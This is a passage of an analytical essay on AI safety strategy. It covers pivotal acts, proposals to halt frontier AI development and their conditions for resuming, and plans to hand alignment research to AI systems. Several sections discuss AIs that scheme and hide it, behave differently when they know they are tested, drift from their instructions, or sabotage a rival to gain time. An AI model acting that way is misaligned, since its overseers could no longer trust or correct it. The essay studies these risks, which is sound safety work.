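Who is right depends largely on whether outsiders can be persuaded in time. MIRI later reported that policymakers and the public took the danger more seriously in 2023 than it had expected. This favours Critch, though agreeing on what to do about the danger is much harder than taking it seriously.

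Another commenter questions whether the first safe AGI would need to stop its rivals. It could develop vaccines, deter attacks and help countries reach agreements, and its lead might keep growing. But the commenter concedes that safety work could slow it down enough for less careful projects to overtake it.

### Replacing a messy problem with a harder one

In the discussion of *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, one critic calls the idea of a pivotal act a wrong-way reduction because it replaces a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder to solve. Engineers make nuclear power plants safe by adding many layers of protection and stopping failures from spreading, not by one heroic intervention. The critic expects most AI safety to come from similar work, and he thinks it helps that developers often want aligned systems for commercial reasons. He also challenges readers to name a pivotal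 act from the past three billion years.

Bensinger replies that AGI is new, so the lack of precedents proves little. He argues that people who followed a general rule against heroic solutions would have no warning if they met the exception. He also thinks people avoid concrete plans because vague ones let them feel more optimistic.

The critic agrees that it is worth asking what safe end a plan leads to, but thinks many small changes may add up to a safe end. If so, there may be no recognisable moment when the danger ends. A rule that requires a decisive event would then never be met, and developers would need a rule based on whether the overall risk is falling.

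### How much time the act would buy

Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, doubts that such an AI would have any good tasks to do. If it destroyed every GPU, everyone would restart the race the next day by building new ones. For the effect to last, the AI would also have to stop people from rebuilding and watch for new kinds of hardware. That is a permanent system of control, and it would have to keep meeting Casper's five conditions. Arbital itself lists a world government that monitors dangerous technology as only a borderline case.

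One of Arbital's examples avoids part of this problem. An AI scans the brains of 50 researchers and runs the copies 10,000 times faster. In one week, each copy could do about 190 years of work on alignment. A fairly short delay would then be enough, though the copies might still fail, or change in unexpected ways over so many years of simulated time.

Rivals are one source of pressure to hurry, and the AI's potential benefits are another. If the project has an AI that might be able to cure most fatal diseases, its leaders will face intense pressure to give it more to do. They could therefore make the next decision too soon, even after the acute risk period is over.

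### Who has the right to act

Wei Dai's other objections would apply even if alignment turned out to be easy. The plan gives a small group the power to change or destroy the world, and most people wouldn't agree to that if they knew about it. A small, secretive team is also unlikely to find all its own mistakes. Cryptography is a simpler field and has public review, yet some widely used algorithms with published security proofs later turned out to be insecure because an assumption was wrong.

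The bounded task makes the problem of power worse in one respect. The owners of a task AGI face the temptation to misuse its power every time they give an instruction, whereas the designers of a Sovereign face it mainly while building it.

Steven Byrnes answers that any group able to build AGI would face these problems. A large international project might be more ethical, but he doesn't expect it to produce a better outcome. Nate Soares of MIRI argues that whoever acts should remove the immediate danger and then return all lasting decisions to a wider process, without imposing their own values. He thinks anyone competent enough to align an AGI would probably be wise enough to do this. That seems optimistic, since technical skill is poor evidence that someone will give up power. A public commitment before the AGI exists would be better evidence, especially if others could enforce it.

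### MIRI's change of strategy

In December 2020, Soares wrote that the research MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". Some MIRI researchers continued their projects, but he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the work to make it their main focus. They thought it was progressing too slowly to be ready before AGI arrived. The plan required an AI good enough for just one task, and its strongest supporters now doubted anyone could build one in time.

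MIRI made policy and communications its priorities in 2023. It now wants the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than people. It said at the time that this was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to succeed than any other plan it knew of. If governments weren't ready to halt, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to halt later.

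An international halt could still count as a pivotal act, or one of Critch's pivotal processes, if it lasts long enough for a second plan to work. It largely avoids the objection that one company would be imposing its will on everyone else. MIRI admits that regulators may find it hard to tell when it is safe to continue. Soares and Yudkowsky therefore favour using the time to make people more intelligent, for example by running copies of human minds on computers, and leaving alignment to these more intelligent people. They consider this less dangerous than building AGI from scratch, and it is easier to tell whether it has worked.

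Byrnes doubts that greater intelligence would be enough. He thinks existing geniuses have done more to advance unsafe AI than safe AI, so having more of them might speed up both. If the enhancement worked by selecting embryos, the halt would also have to last about 20 years, until the first enhanced researchers could start work.

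## Halting by agreement, and the conditions for resuming

The halt that MIRI now wants would need answers to Anthropic's three questions about any pause: what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. That is a condition for joining a pause, and it leaves open how dangerous AI has to become before the pause starts and how safe AI has to be before the pause ends.

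In *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, criticises Anthropic for raising the three questions without answering any of them. Hahn asks what alignment research would have to achieve, how well people would have to understand what happens inside the models, and which institutions would have to exist. Hahn argues that without such conditions, a pause only defers the problem.

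### Halts with no end date

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. In a 2023 open letter, the institute had called for a six-month pause. The new statement replaces the fixed period with these two conditions, but it doesn't define them or specify who would judge whether they have been met.

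Whether researchers have reached a consensus depends on how consensus is defined. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), 38% of researchers surveyed in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would turn out extremely badly. Researchers had therefore reached a consensus two years before the statement came out if that means a majority who put the risk below 10%, but they may never reach one if it means that 95% of them put the risk below 1%.

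A paper by Scher and his co-authors at MIRI includes the full text of a draft agreement. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations and monitors those above 10^22. Two open models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, were trained with four to five times the upper limit. People could keep using existing AI, but research that advances toward superintelligence would be illegal.

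To make cheating harder, the coalition would also ban clusters of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 10^15 useful operations a second, the largest unmonitored cluster would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. A small group could therefore break the monitoring rule unnoticed, but would struggle to complete a banned run.

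These limits are much more precise than the condition for ending the halt. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last "potentially decades", until people can develop superintelligence safely. An Executive Council, initially made up of the US and China, would govern the agreement and could change the limits.

In MIRI's earlier scenario, Off Switch and Halt, once governments use the off switch, the halt lasts until there is justified confidence that development can resume without catastrophe. This test is better than consensus in one respect, because a few stubborn dissenters can't prolong the halt if the evidence is strong. But someone still has to decide whether the confidence is justified, so the choice of judge matters even more.

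Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty of unlimited duration, which is a normal legal term that the Chemical Weapons Convention also uses. The ban on chemical weapons is meant to be permanent, but Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people with enhanced intelligence will eventually solve alignment, so their condition for resuming AI development depends on researchers who don't exist yet.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, expects this to take more than a decade if it relies on biological brains. Scientists would have to develop the enhancement, create the enhanced people and then wait for them to do the research at human speed. Copies of human minds running on computers could work much faster, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on the technology. He also points out that enhanced people might seek power for themselves, much as a misaligned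 AI might. Ordinary people would then have to judge an alignment solution they might not understand, and they might not be able to trust the researchers who produced it.

### Timed waits and official approval

In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) so that work on preventing risks could keep up, but he rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that includes a waiting period. A company that finishes a model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially.

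This answers all three questions, but by default the wait ends whether or not the model has been shown to be safe. If auditors are still studying the model on day 90 and the agency does nothing, the model can start work on its successor. To prevent this, the law would have to keep the model out of capabilities research until it passed its audits. The law would also need to define "significantly greater", or a company could avoid the wait by making many small improvements.

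Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, likes the idea but wants a longer wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and they are based on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every incremental improvement from January 2027.

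Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which is shorter than Amodei himself recommended. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to commercial pressure. Lifland estimates that the shorter wait would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if Anthropic kept it up throughout the transition.

The company has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models. It moved the start from November to January and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters for detecting misuse improve. Unlike the 14-day wait, both holds have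 safety conditions, but Anthropic decides when it has met them. The delay to pretraining may also achieve little, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland estimates from his model that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. In July, 1,171 employees of the leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. They wanted the option to gain time, but didn't propose what should trigger a slowdown,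 what should end it or who should decide. Since then, the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomes this, but a hotline can't be used to verify that a rival has stopped training.

Members of Congress have gone further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals, none of which was law on December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act has the clearest condition, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Anthropic reports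 that the length of the tasks AI can complete has been doubling roughly every four months. At that pace, models could complete tasks more than 20 times as long by the end of those 18 months.

A condition on release also leaves a gap, because a company can use a model to build its successor without releasing it. Amodei's proposal covers this, since the government could also block internal training and use. His company, Anthropic, has lobbied for less. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers to be much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He thinks the draft might even have made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

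Measured against the three questions, the main proposals look like this:

| Proposal | What starts it | What lifts it | Who decides | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Nothing further; the ban should start now | Broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in | Not specified | Public statement without legal force |
| MIRI's draft agreement | The US and China agree to it | People can develop superintelligence safely | Executive Council, initially the US and China | Draft |
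| Off Switch and Halt | Governments decide to use the off switch | Justified confidence that resuming is safe | Not settled | Research scenario |
| Treaty of unlimited duration | Governments join | No end date; enhanced people solve alignment first | Not settled | Proposal |
| Employees' letter | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Request to the US government |
| 60 to 90 day wait | A company finishes a much stronger model | The time runs out | An agency can extend it | Proposal; Anthropic waits 14 days |
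| Anthropic's delay to pretraining | Anthropic's own decision | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress | Anthropic | In force until at least January |
| MONITOR Act | A company wants to release an advanced model | The government approves it | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Bill before Congress |

The halts that would last longest have the vaguest conditions for resuming development. This is partly unavoidable, since nobody knows what a solution to alignment will look like, but it means their supporters may disagree about when to resume.

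### Building the ability to stop

Carlsmith argues that governments and companies should "build the brakes" before they decide whether to use them. If humanity can survive some realistic scenarios only by slowing AI down, a world that can't slow it down has no plan for them. The brakes include ways to track chips, inspect data centres and make dangerous training illegal. Since arms-control inspections took decades to develop, waiting for clear evidence of danger could leave too little time to build the brakes.

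He also thinks people overestimate how hard it is to get rivals to cooperate. The AI race may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as it expects the other to. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. People often treat the race instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

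To see what follows, suppose your country values a future it controls at 100, a shared future at 75, a future its rival controls at 50, and extinction at zero. If both race, each is equally likely to finish first. With these invented values, your country's expected results are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 67.5 | 20 |
| You race | 50 | 35 |

Whether one side races or holds back, the other gains nothing by doing the opposite. A country that is unsure what its rival is doing should hold back as long as the chance of secret racing is below about 54%. If it values a shared future at only 60, the limit drops to 21%. Inspectors therefore don't have to prove that nobody is cheating, only keep the chance of it below the limit. But a government that doesn't believe in the danger will see little reason to hold back, however good the inspections are.

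Carlsmith prefers a standard that applies again at each new level of capability, with a realistic way to meet it. He doesn't expect one long pause in which researchers solve alignment for good. Such a standard suits the iterated process because each approval covers only the next generation, and regulators can learn from that generation before they judge another. It also requires the halt to allow alignment research, including research by AIs, and the computing power those AIs need.

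### Who can inspect the evidence

Within one country, approval could work much as it does for aircraft. A company would submit a safety case to a neutral regulator, which would check it without building AI itself or passing the company's secrets to competitors.

Carlsmith thinks this could break down between rival countries. Suppose an American company wants to train a stronger model, and an international body can judge the model's safety only by seeing how the company will build it. If some of the inspectors come from China, the US government will assume that the methods will leak. The leaks would speed up any secret Chinese project and so shorten the time the halt could hold. China would have the same worry about American inspectors. Even a precise condition for resuming doesn't help if neither side will show the other evidence of having met it.

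One solution is for everyone to share their methods, but the leading country would have to give up its advantage. Another is to allow no approvals, but then the halt has no way to end. Carlsmith suggests that AI verification tools or more neutral evaluators might help, though nobody has yet shown that rivals would accept them.

Lifland's group prefers caps on the computing power that companies use for AI research, partly because people will disagree about whether a model is safe enough. Inspectors can measure computing power without deciding whether a model is aligned, so a cap is easier to enforce than a safety standard. But a cap alone doesn't determine when it should be raised.

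### How a halt could fail

A strict rule for resuming gives small groups a veto. Suppose five governments judge whether a system is safe, and each independently gets the answer right 80% of the time:

| Votes needed to resume | Chance of approving a safe system | Chance of approving an unsafe system |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 33% | 0.03% |
| Any three | 94% | 6% |

Requiring all five votes stops almost every unsafe system but also blocks two-thirds of safe systems. That can still be the right choice, since approving an unsafe superintelligence is far worse than waiting. The rule also has to limit repeat applications. If a developer could submit an unsafe system ten times and get an independent judgement each time, the three-vote rule would have a 45% chance of approving it at least once.

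Governments may also vote for reasons other than safety. A country that is behind in AI benefits from a longer halt, and one that is ahead may want to resume early. If the council consisted of only the US and China and required both votes, either could block a safe system for years. Requiring consensus among scientists creates a similar problem. If 95% must agree, just over 5% can prolong the halt indefinitely, and AI companies can try to influence the result by employing many of the experts.

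A fixed limit on computing power gets weaker as algorithms improve. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every 8 months (range 5 to 14). At that rate, if everyone else stands still, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up after log₂(10) × 8 months, or about 2.2 years. A project with a hundredth would need about 4.4 years. MIRI's draft limits training runs to 10^24 operations. After five years at the same rate, a run at that limit would achieve as much as one of 1.8 × 10^26 operations today, so the coalition would have to keep lowering the limit.

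Research progress would probably slow during a halt because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, though existing AIs could speed it up. Scher and colleagues would ban the research as well, but Carlsmith thinks that policing ideas would require much more frightening surveillance than tracking chips. He therefore expects a halt based on computing power to hold for at least a few years, but doubts it could last for decades.

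Chips could also keep improving for other uses during a halt. If they continue to become 40% more energy-efficient each year, a ten-year halt would end with chips that do about 29 times as much work on the same electricity. Once governments lifted the halt, or it collapsed, developers could skip several generations of AI. That would defeat the purpose of using each generation to make the next one safe, so the rule for resuming should limit the size of the first step.

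The last danger is that someone cheats or leaves. Anthropic notes that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever continues in secret could take the lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the US and China stopped, the next country might catch up in a couple of years. A new government could also withdraw openly. Carlsmith thinks that enforcement may ultimately depend on the threat of cyberattacks or military strikes, and that countries could build approved data centres where rivals can easily hit them. Such measures would make an agreement more credible but its collapse more dangerous.

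### The case against pausing

A critic can accept that superintelligence might kill everyone and still oppose a halt. If the halt binds only some countries, the most careful developers stop and the others catch up. If it binds everyone, someone has to monitor chips all over the world and be willing to attack those who refuse. As algorithms improve, smaller computers become dangerous, so the monitoring has to become more intrusive every year. Whoever runs this system gains enormous power and can use a vague condition for lifting the halt as an excuse to keep it in place, so the halt most likely to succeed is also the most likely to become permanent. Delay also leads to deaths that AI could have prevented and prolongs other dangers.

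Hahn adds that arms control worked by managing the deployment of weapons, never by pausing physics research. In Hahn's view, the balance of power gave both sides a reason to comply with arms control, but AI is so central to US-China competition that complying with a pause would be strategically irrational for either country. Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that careful companies can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts the claim about careful companies without really arguing for it.

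Carlsmith shares many of the critics' concerns, mainly about concentrated power, but also about giving authoritarian governments an advantage and provoking a political backlash. He criticises advocates who would demand formal proof or near-total consensus before resuming, because other dangers continue during a halt. But he thinks political will could change quickly once AI's effects become obvious. As Yudkowsky and Soares note, the Allies in the Second World War mobilised at least 60 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money.

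The critics' case is strongest against a halt of several decades, because much of their case depends on monitoring becoming more and more intrusive. A halt of a few years could rely mainly on tracking chips, and those years would probably be the most useful for safety research. But they may not be enough. Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small. He wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate a deal with China, such as Plan A, his group's proposal. If China were determined to race anyway, he would want the US to resume, but as slowly as it could without losing.

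If Lifland is right about the time needed and Carlsmith is right about the time available, the halt would probably break down before anyone met the condition for lifting it. An agreement should also specify what happens if enforcement starts to fail. Carlsmith suggests adjusting the safety standards when unapproved projects are catching up. But if developers know the standards will fall whenever a rival gets close, they have less reason to help catch the rival. Before the halt begins, the parties would have to agree how far the standards could fall and what evidence of a secret project would justify lowering them.

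## Handing the remaining work to AI systems

If a halt never begins, or breaks down before researchers have solved alignment, someone still has to finish the work. Joshua Clymer thinks AIs should do it, and that human safety researchers should aim to make themselves obsolete. In his view, their job ends when AIs can do the remaining research better than humans can and people have good reason to trust those AIs, even if nobody yet knows how to align superintelligence.

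Clymer calls this "passing the buck", and a company could do it without noticing. Suppose AIs complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day. A person who approves the results can still veto them, but it would take 5,000 people working eight-hour days to spend as long on the work as the AIs did. By Clymer's definition, the company has passed the buck once AIs do most of its software research and human oversight no longer makes much difference to safety.

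To do this safely, the company needs AIs that are more capable than the people they replace at every part of the job, and at least as trustworthy until the job is done. Both conditions compare AIs with people, who also make mistakes and leak secrets. Clymer's *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025) therefore requires only that the AIs reach better conclusions than people otherwise would. A comparison is easier to test than an absolute level of risk, but a company could meet both conditions while the risk was still very high, for example by replacing people who would fail 60% of the time with AIs that would fail 50% of the time.

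### What people hand over and what they keep

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a handoff. The AIs would do the safety research, work out strategy, build their successors, and deal with outside dangers such as rival AI projects and bioweapons. People would still make the decisions that depend on values, such as how to govern the Earth in the long run and what to do with the resources of space. The AIs would stay corrigible to a group of people or an institution, perhaps part of the US government, whereas a Sovereign would act on its own after the handoff.

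In *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo distinguishes handing off trust from handing off decisions. People hand off trust when they rely on AIs that could do them serious harm, and they hand off decisions when the AIs act without asking. A company could be confident that its AIs are honest and obedient and still not want them to decide everything.

Greenblatt's full handoff includes both, but a handoff can happen one task at a time. If the AIs are good at everything except strategy, people can make the strategic choices until a later generation of AIs can take over. This is slower, because the AIs have to wait for people who may need weeks to understand the situation.

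### Why the first AIs in charge should be fairly weak

Greenblatt wants to hand the remaining work to AIs that are only slightly more capable than they need to be to automate safety research and strategy. They would be about as smart as the best human experts, though they might work more than 30 times as fast. He expects more capable AIs to be more likely to scheme and better at hiding it. Weaker AIs are also easier to oversee on any given task and do less damage if someone steals them.

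A smarter AI would finish sooner, but Greenblatt thinks this matters little, because the slow part is the human work before the handoff. Suppose people need three months to prepare, and the AIs then do work that would take people 20 months. That work takes one month at 20 times human speed and about a day at 500 times. Making the AIs 25 times as fast therefore shortens the whole process only from four months to about three. The first AIs can also decide for themselves whether to build and trust a more capable generation, after studying the question for longer than people could.

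Companies may be tempted to keep postponing the handoff while they scale up, because handing over sounds scarier than training a stronger model. Greenblatt would welcome a slowdown that left more time to prepare, but thinks it would be bad to scale up while putting off the preparation.

The minimum capability needed for a handoff might itself be dangerous. Alignment research provides few examples, so AIs may need to learn from limited data as efficiently as top human experts do. An AI with that ability could train on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime, and might quickly become vastly superhuman. Greenblatt guesses that a handoff doesn't require this ability, but he isn't confident, and says the doubt makes a handoff look substantially less attractive.

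Developers could lower the minimum by concentrating on the skills that safety work needs most, such as forecasting and research on confusing questions. Commercial pressure won't necessarily produce these skills, because progress in coding is much easier to measure and sell.

### The basin of good deference

The first AIs in charge don't have to be perfectly aligned if they reliably improve their successors. Greenblatt describes AIs as being in a "Basin of Good Deference" if they would make each new generation more aligned, wiser and more competent without causing a catastrophe. This extends an older idea that a sufficiently corrigible AI helps people make it more corrigible. Obedience alone isn't enough, because an obedient AI with poor judgement could unintentionally build a dangerous successor.

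A simple example shows what the basin requires. Suppose the first generation has 10 serious flaws, and each later generation removes half of the flaws it inherits and adds one new one. The number falls to 6, then 4, then 3, and settles at 2. If each generation removes only 5% of the inherited flaws, the number rises slowly towards 20. If 15 flaws are enough to cause a catastrophe, the second process reaches that number in the 14th generation after the first, even though both processes start with the same AI.

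Someone deciding whether to hand the remaining work to AI systems therefore needs evidence about how well those systems correct their successors, as well as how good they are now. A developer could plant flaws in a weaker model, ask the AI systems to improve it, and count how many of the flaws they find, though this wouldn't measure how well they find kinds of flaws that nobody knows how to plant.

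Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but unsure how it works or how hard it is to get into. If the basin doesn't exist, people could still hand over other tasks, but they would need a different ending for the process. He mentions copies of human minds running on computers, or a pause of several decades, and expects both to be harder to achieve.

He suggests aiming for AIs that match top human experts in safety research and judgement, and that behave about as well as a diverse group of fairly virtuous safety researchers. They would have to stay that way through an enormous amount of work. He imagines up to hundreds of thousands of copies running at 50 times human speed for months. Four months at that speed is almost 17 years of thinking, during which the copies could talk each other into strange beliefs or drift away from their instructions.

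Safety researchers disagree about basic questions, but Greenblatt mostly doesn't take this to mean that expert-level judgement is inadequate. He names four people with very different views, including Kokotajlo and MIRI's Nate Soares, and thinks AIs with judgement comparable to any of theirs would probably be good enough. Worse choices might make the work five times slower, but experiments can settle many of the disagreements, and the AIs would have enough labour to pursue several approaches at once. This argument seems more convincing for choosing between research projects than for deciding whether to build a more capable successor, because one mistake there could be irreversible.

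### What it costs to stay in the basin

The AIs have to keep improving alignment and judgement while they improve capabilities. Greenblatt calls the extra effort a tax, measured as a percentage of the effort spent on capabilities. It resembles Cotton-Barratt's safety tax, but it also covers work on wisdom and good strategy. The tax could be negligible if researchers find lasting solutions before the handoff, or it could be 1,000% or more.

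Suppose the AIs could finish in one month if they worked only on capabilities, and that the time needed grows in proportion to the effort. A tax of 100% then adds one month, 300% adds three months, and 1,000% adds ten. Of these, a company with a one-month lead over a careless rival has enough time for only the 100% tax. At 300%, its AIs would have to gain another two months, for example by negotiating with the rival, sharing alignment methods with it or sabotaging it. Sabotage could provoke retaliation, so the AIs couldn't count on it to save time.

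The period the tax has to cover can end in two ways. The AIs may become capable enough to stabilise the situation easily, after which rivals no longer force them to hurry. Alternatively, progress may stall. Greenblatt is mainly concerned with a software-only singularity, in which AIs rapidly improve AI software without needing more chips. If those improvements stop, the AIs have more time to catch up on safety, but this ending is less secure because progress could restart.

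Greenblatt tentatively estimates that AIs with a good start would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a small or moderate lead, such as one month. The overall chance of success is lower because the start could be bad. If the chance of a good start were 60% and a bad start always failed, the overall chance would be about 54%. He says a rushed handoff "poses huge risks" and would much prefer more time. He gives no calculation for the 90% figure, so it is best read as one experienced researcher's judgement.

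### Tests before a handoff

Greenblatt proposes a range of tests for AIs that might take over the remaining work. He assumes that developers have separately ruled out scheming, tampering with the training data, and AIs behaving differently because they know they are being tested. If developers haven't ruled these out, a good result would mean much less.

| Test | What it can show | Main limitation |
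|---|---|---|
| Real safety research under supervision | Whether the AIs do good work that people can check | People can't judge the hardest work |
| Research in another field, such as string theory, with the known results removed from training | Whether the AIs can make progress from an early stage of a field | Expensive, and says less about strategic decisions |
| Unpublished research by groups such as MIRI | Whether the AIs can match conceptual work that they haven't seen | Experts may disagree about whether the original was right |
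| Interviews, exams and benchmarks | Specific skills, and how the AIs decide particular cases | A poor guide to performance over months |
| Staged chances to cheat | Whether the AIs take an easy reward they shouldn't | Can miss long-term plans |
| Forecasts about events the AIs haven't seen | Judgement under uncertainty, scored against what happened | Practice can teach a narrow skill |
| Training with weaker supervision, then testing with stronger supervision | How far good behaviour extends beyond what the trainers could check | Developers still have to extrapolate to the real job |
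| A long trial project | Whether good behaviour lasts | Slow to repeat, and too risky for the most dangerous tasks |

A long trial could cover a large part of the job. If the AIs work at 50 times human speed and would have five months after the handoff, a one-month trial lets them do about four years of human work. Developers would then have to extrapolate by only a factor of five. But people could take years to check that work in fields where judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.

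Greenblatt doesn't set a pass mark, and says he is very unsure how to turn the results into a probability of success. He would hand over when doing so looks better than the alternatives, which could mean accepting a very high level of risk if time is running out. In a comment on *Types of Handoff to AIs*, he adds that handing off trust may well make sense despite a serious chance that the AIs are scheming, if every other option is worse.

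The decision resembles the earlier problem of when to launch, because each month that people spend preparing is a month the AIs don't get. Here is an invented example for a company with a four-month lead, using Greenblatt's 90% for the last row:

| Preparation | Chance of a good start | Time left for the AIs | Chance of success after a good start | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 4 months | 98% | 49% |
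| 1 month | 65% | 3 months | 97% | 63% |
| 2 months | 72% | 2 months | 95% | 68% |
| 3 months | 74% | 1 month | 90% | 67% |

The company should hand over the remaining work after two months, when another month of preparation would take away more than it adds. If the AIs needed very little time, the company should prepare for longer. Nobody can currently fill in these columns reliably, but a company that claims to be ready should at least be able to say what it thinks another month would achieve.

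### Research that people can check

How much the AIs need to be trusted depends on how well people can check the research. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) sorts research by how people evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate has a single score, such as how often a model cheats on coding tasks. Ordinary science is harder to evaluate because researchers have to interpret results, but they can test an interpretation with another experiment or check a proof.

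People have to judge conceptual research by thinking and arguing alone, because no experiment or proof can settle it at the time. Carlsmith's examples from other fields are philosophy, predictions about the distant future and some political debates, where disagreements last far longer than in physics. In alignment, this kind of research includes identifying new threats, choosing an overall strategy and combining many findings into a safety case. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense because it made predictions that astronomers could test.

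Carlsmith would automate experimental research first and use it to find better ways of judging conceptual research. For example, physicists who don't know string theory could use an AI to try to reproduce hidden results from that field. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI helps people find them. To learn how far good behaviour extends, they could train an AI on easy physics problems, test it on harder ones that they can still mark, and use the result to predict how it will do on problems they can't mark.

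This plan doesn't necessarily end in a handoff. Carlsmith's first goal is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as top human experts. People could keep reviewing its work and step in only when they saw a problem. He argues that an alignment MVP is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, so anyone who could build the superintelligence directly could build the MVP first. He is cautiously optimistic that the MVP won't require major conceptual advances that can't be tested by experiment, though a safety case for it would still be partly conceptual.

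The order of work is sensible, but the conceptual part may remain the bottleneck. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay points out that capabilities research can ultimately rely on objective measures such as revenue, and that developers can recover from a failure and try again. Alignment research has to rely on human judgement, and some failures are permanent. If these differences make alignment research inherently harder to automate, extra effort can't fully make up for them. One writer of *AI 2040 Plan A*, the proposal from Lifland's group, also concedes that making AIs good enough at philosophy for a handoff may be very difficult.

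### The arithmetic of handing over early

One reason to hand off early is that human researchers may be too slow to meet a deadline. Suppose a careless rival is three months from a software-only singularity, and a responsible company needs to make 25 to 125 years of intellectual progress to deal with this safely. The company would have to work 100 to 500 times as fast as human researchers.

AIs might be able to work this fast. If they think 50 times as fast as people, and replacing 1,000 researchers with 100,000 copies multiplies progress by another 10 to 20, they would make progress 500 to 1,000 times as fast. Working day and night could triple that. Even if training and testing used up half of the three months, which would double the required speed to between 200 and 1,000 times, the AIs would still be faster than required.

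People can't check work that quickly. To finish 25 years of work in three months, human reviewers could spend at most 1% of the time people would have needed to do the work, and for 125 years of work, at most 0.2%. If AI assistance made reviewers ten times as productive, they could check only 2.5 years of research in three months, a tenth of the 25-year minimum. The company would therefore have to trust most of the work without checking it, so it matters a lot that the AIs aren't scheming.

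The estimate of AI speed leaves out experiments, which take time however fast the AIs think. Suppose experiments take up five of the 25 years, and more chips and better planning can make them only ten times faster. They would still take six months, twice as long as the company has. The AIs would then need to gain time as well as do the research.

The deadline also determines how much risk of scheming is worth accepting. Suppose that if people keep checking everything, the AIs can't take over, but there is a 40% chance that the rival causes a catastrophe. Suppose also that handing over succeeds 90% of the time if the AIs aren't scheming and never if they are. Handing over is then better as long as the chance of scheming is below:

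1 − (0.6 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 33%

If the chance of a catastrophe from the rival were only 10%, handing over would never be better. A reliable agreement to halt would therefore remove most of the case for an early handoff. That case is strongest for a company that has a short lead, faces a reckless rival and has no realistic way to slow anyone down.

### Research that looks right and isn't

All of these calculations assume that AIs that aren't scheming will probably produce good research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that honest AIs could still convince a developer that a dangerous model is safe. The paper focuses on tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people reliably judge poorly. An AI trained on people's approval of such work learns to produce whatever they approve of, including work they approve by mistake.

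Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder to find than those in human research. Training removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Some mistakes will also be unlike any a person would make. For instance, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it. Reviewers would also have far more research to check than before, and some of it might rest on arguments that no person could follow.

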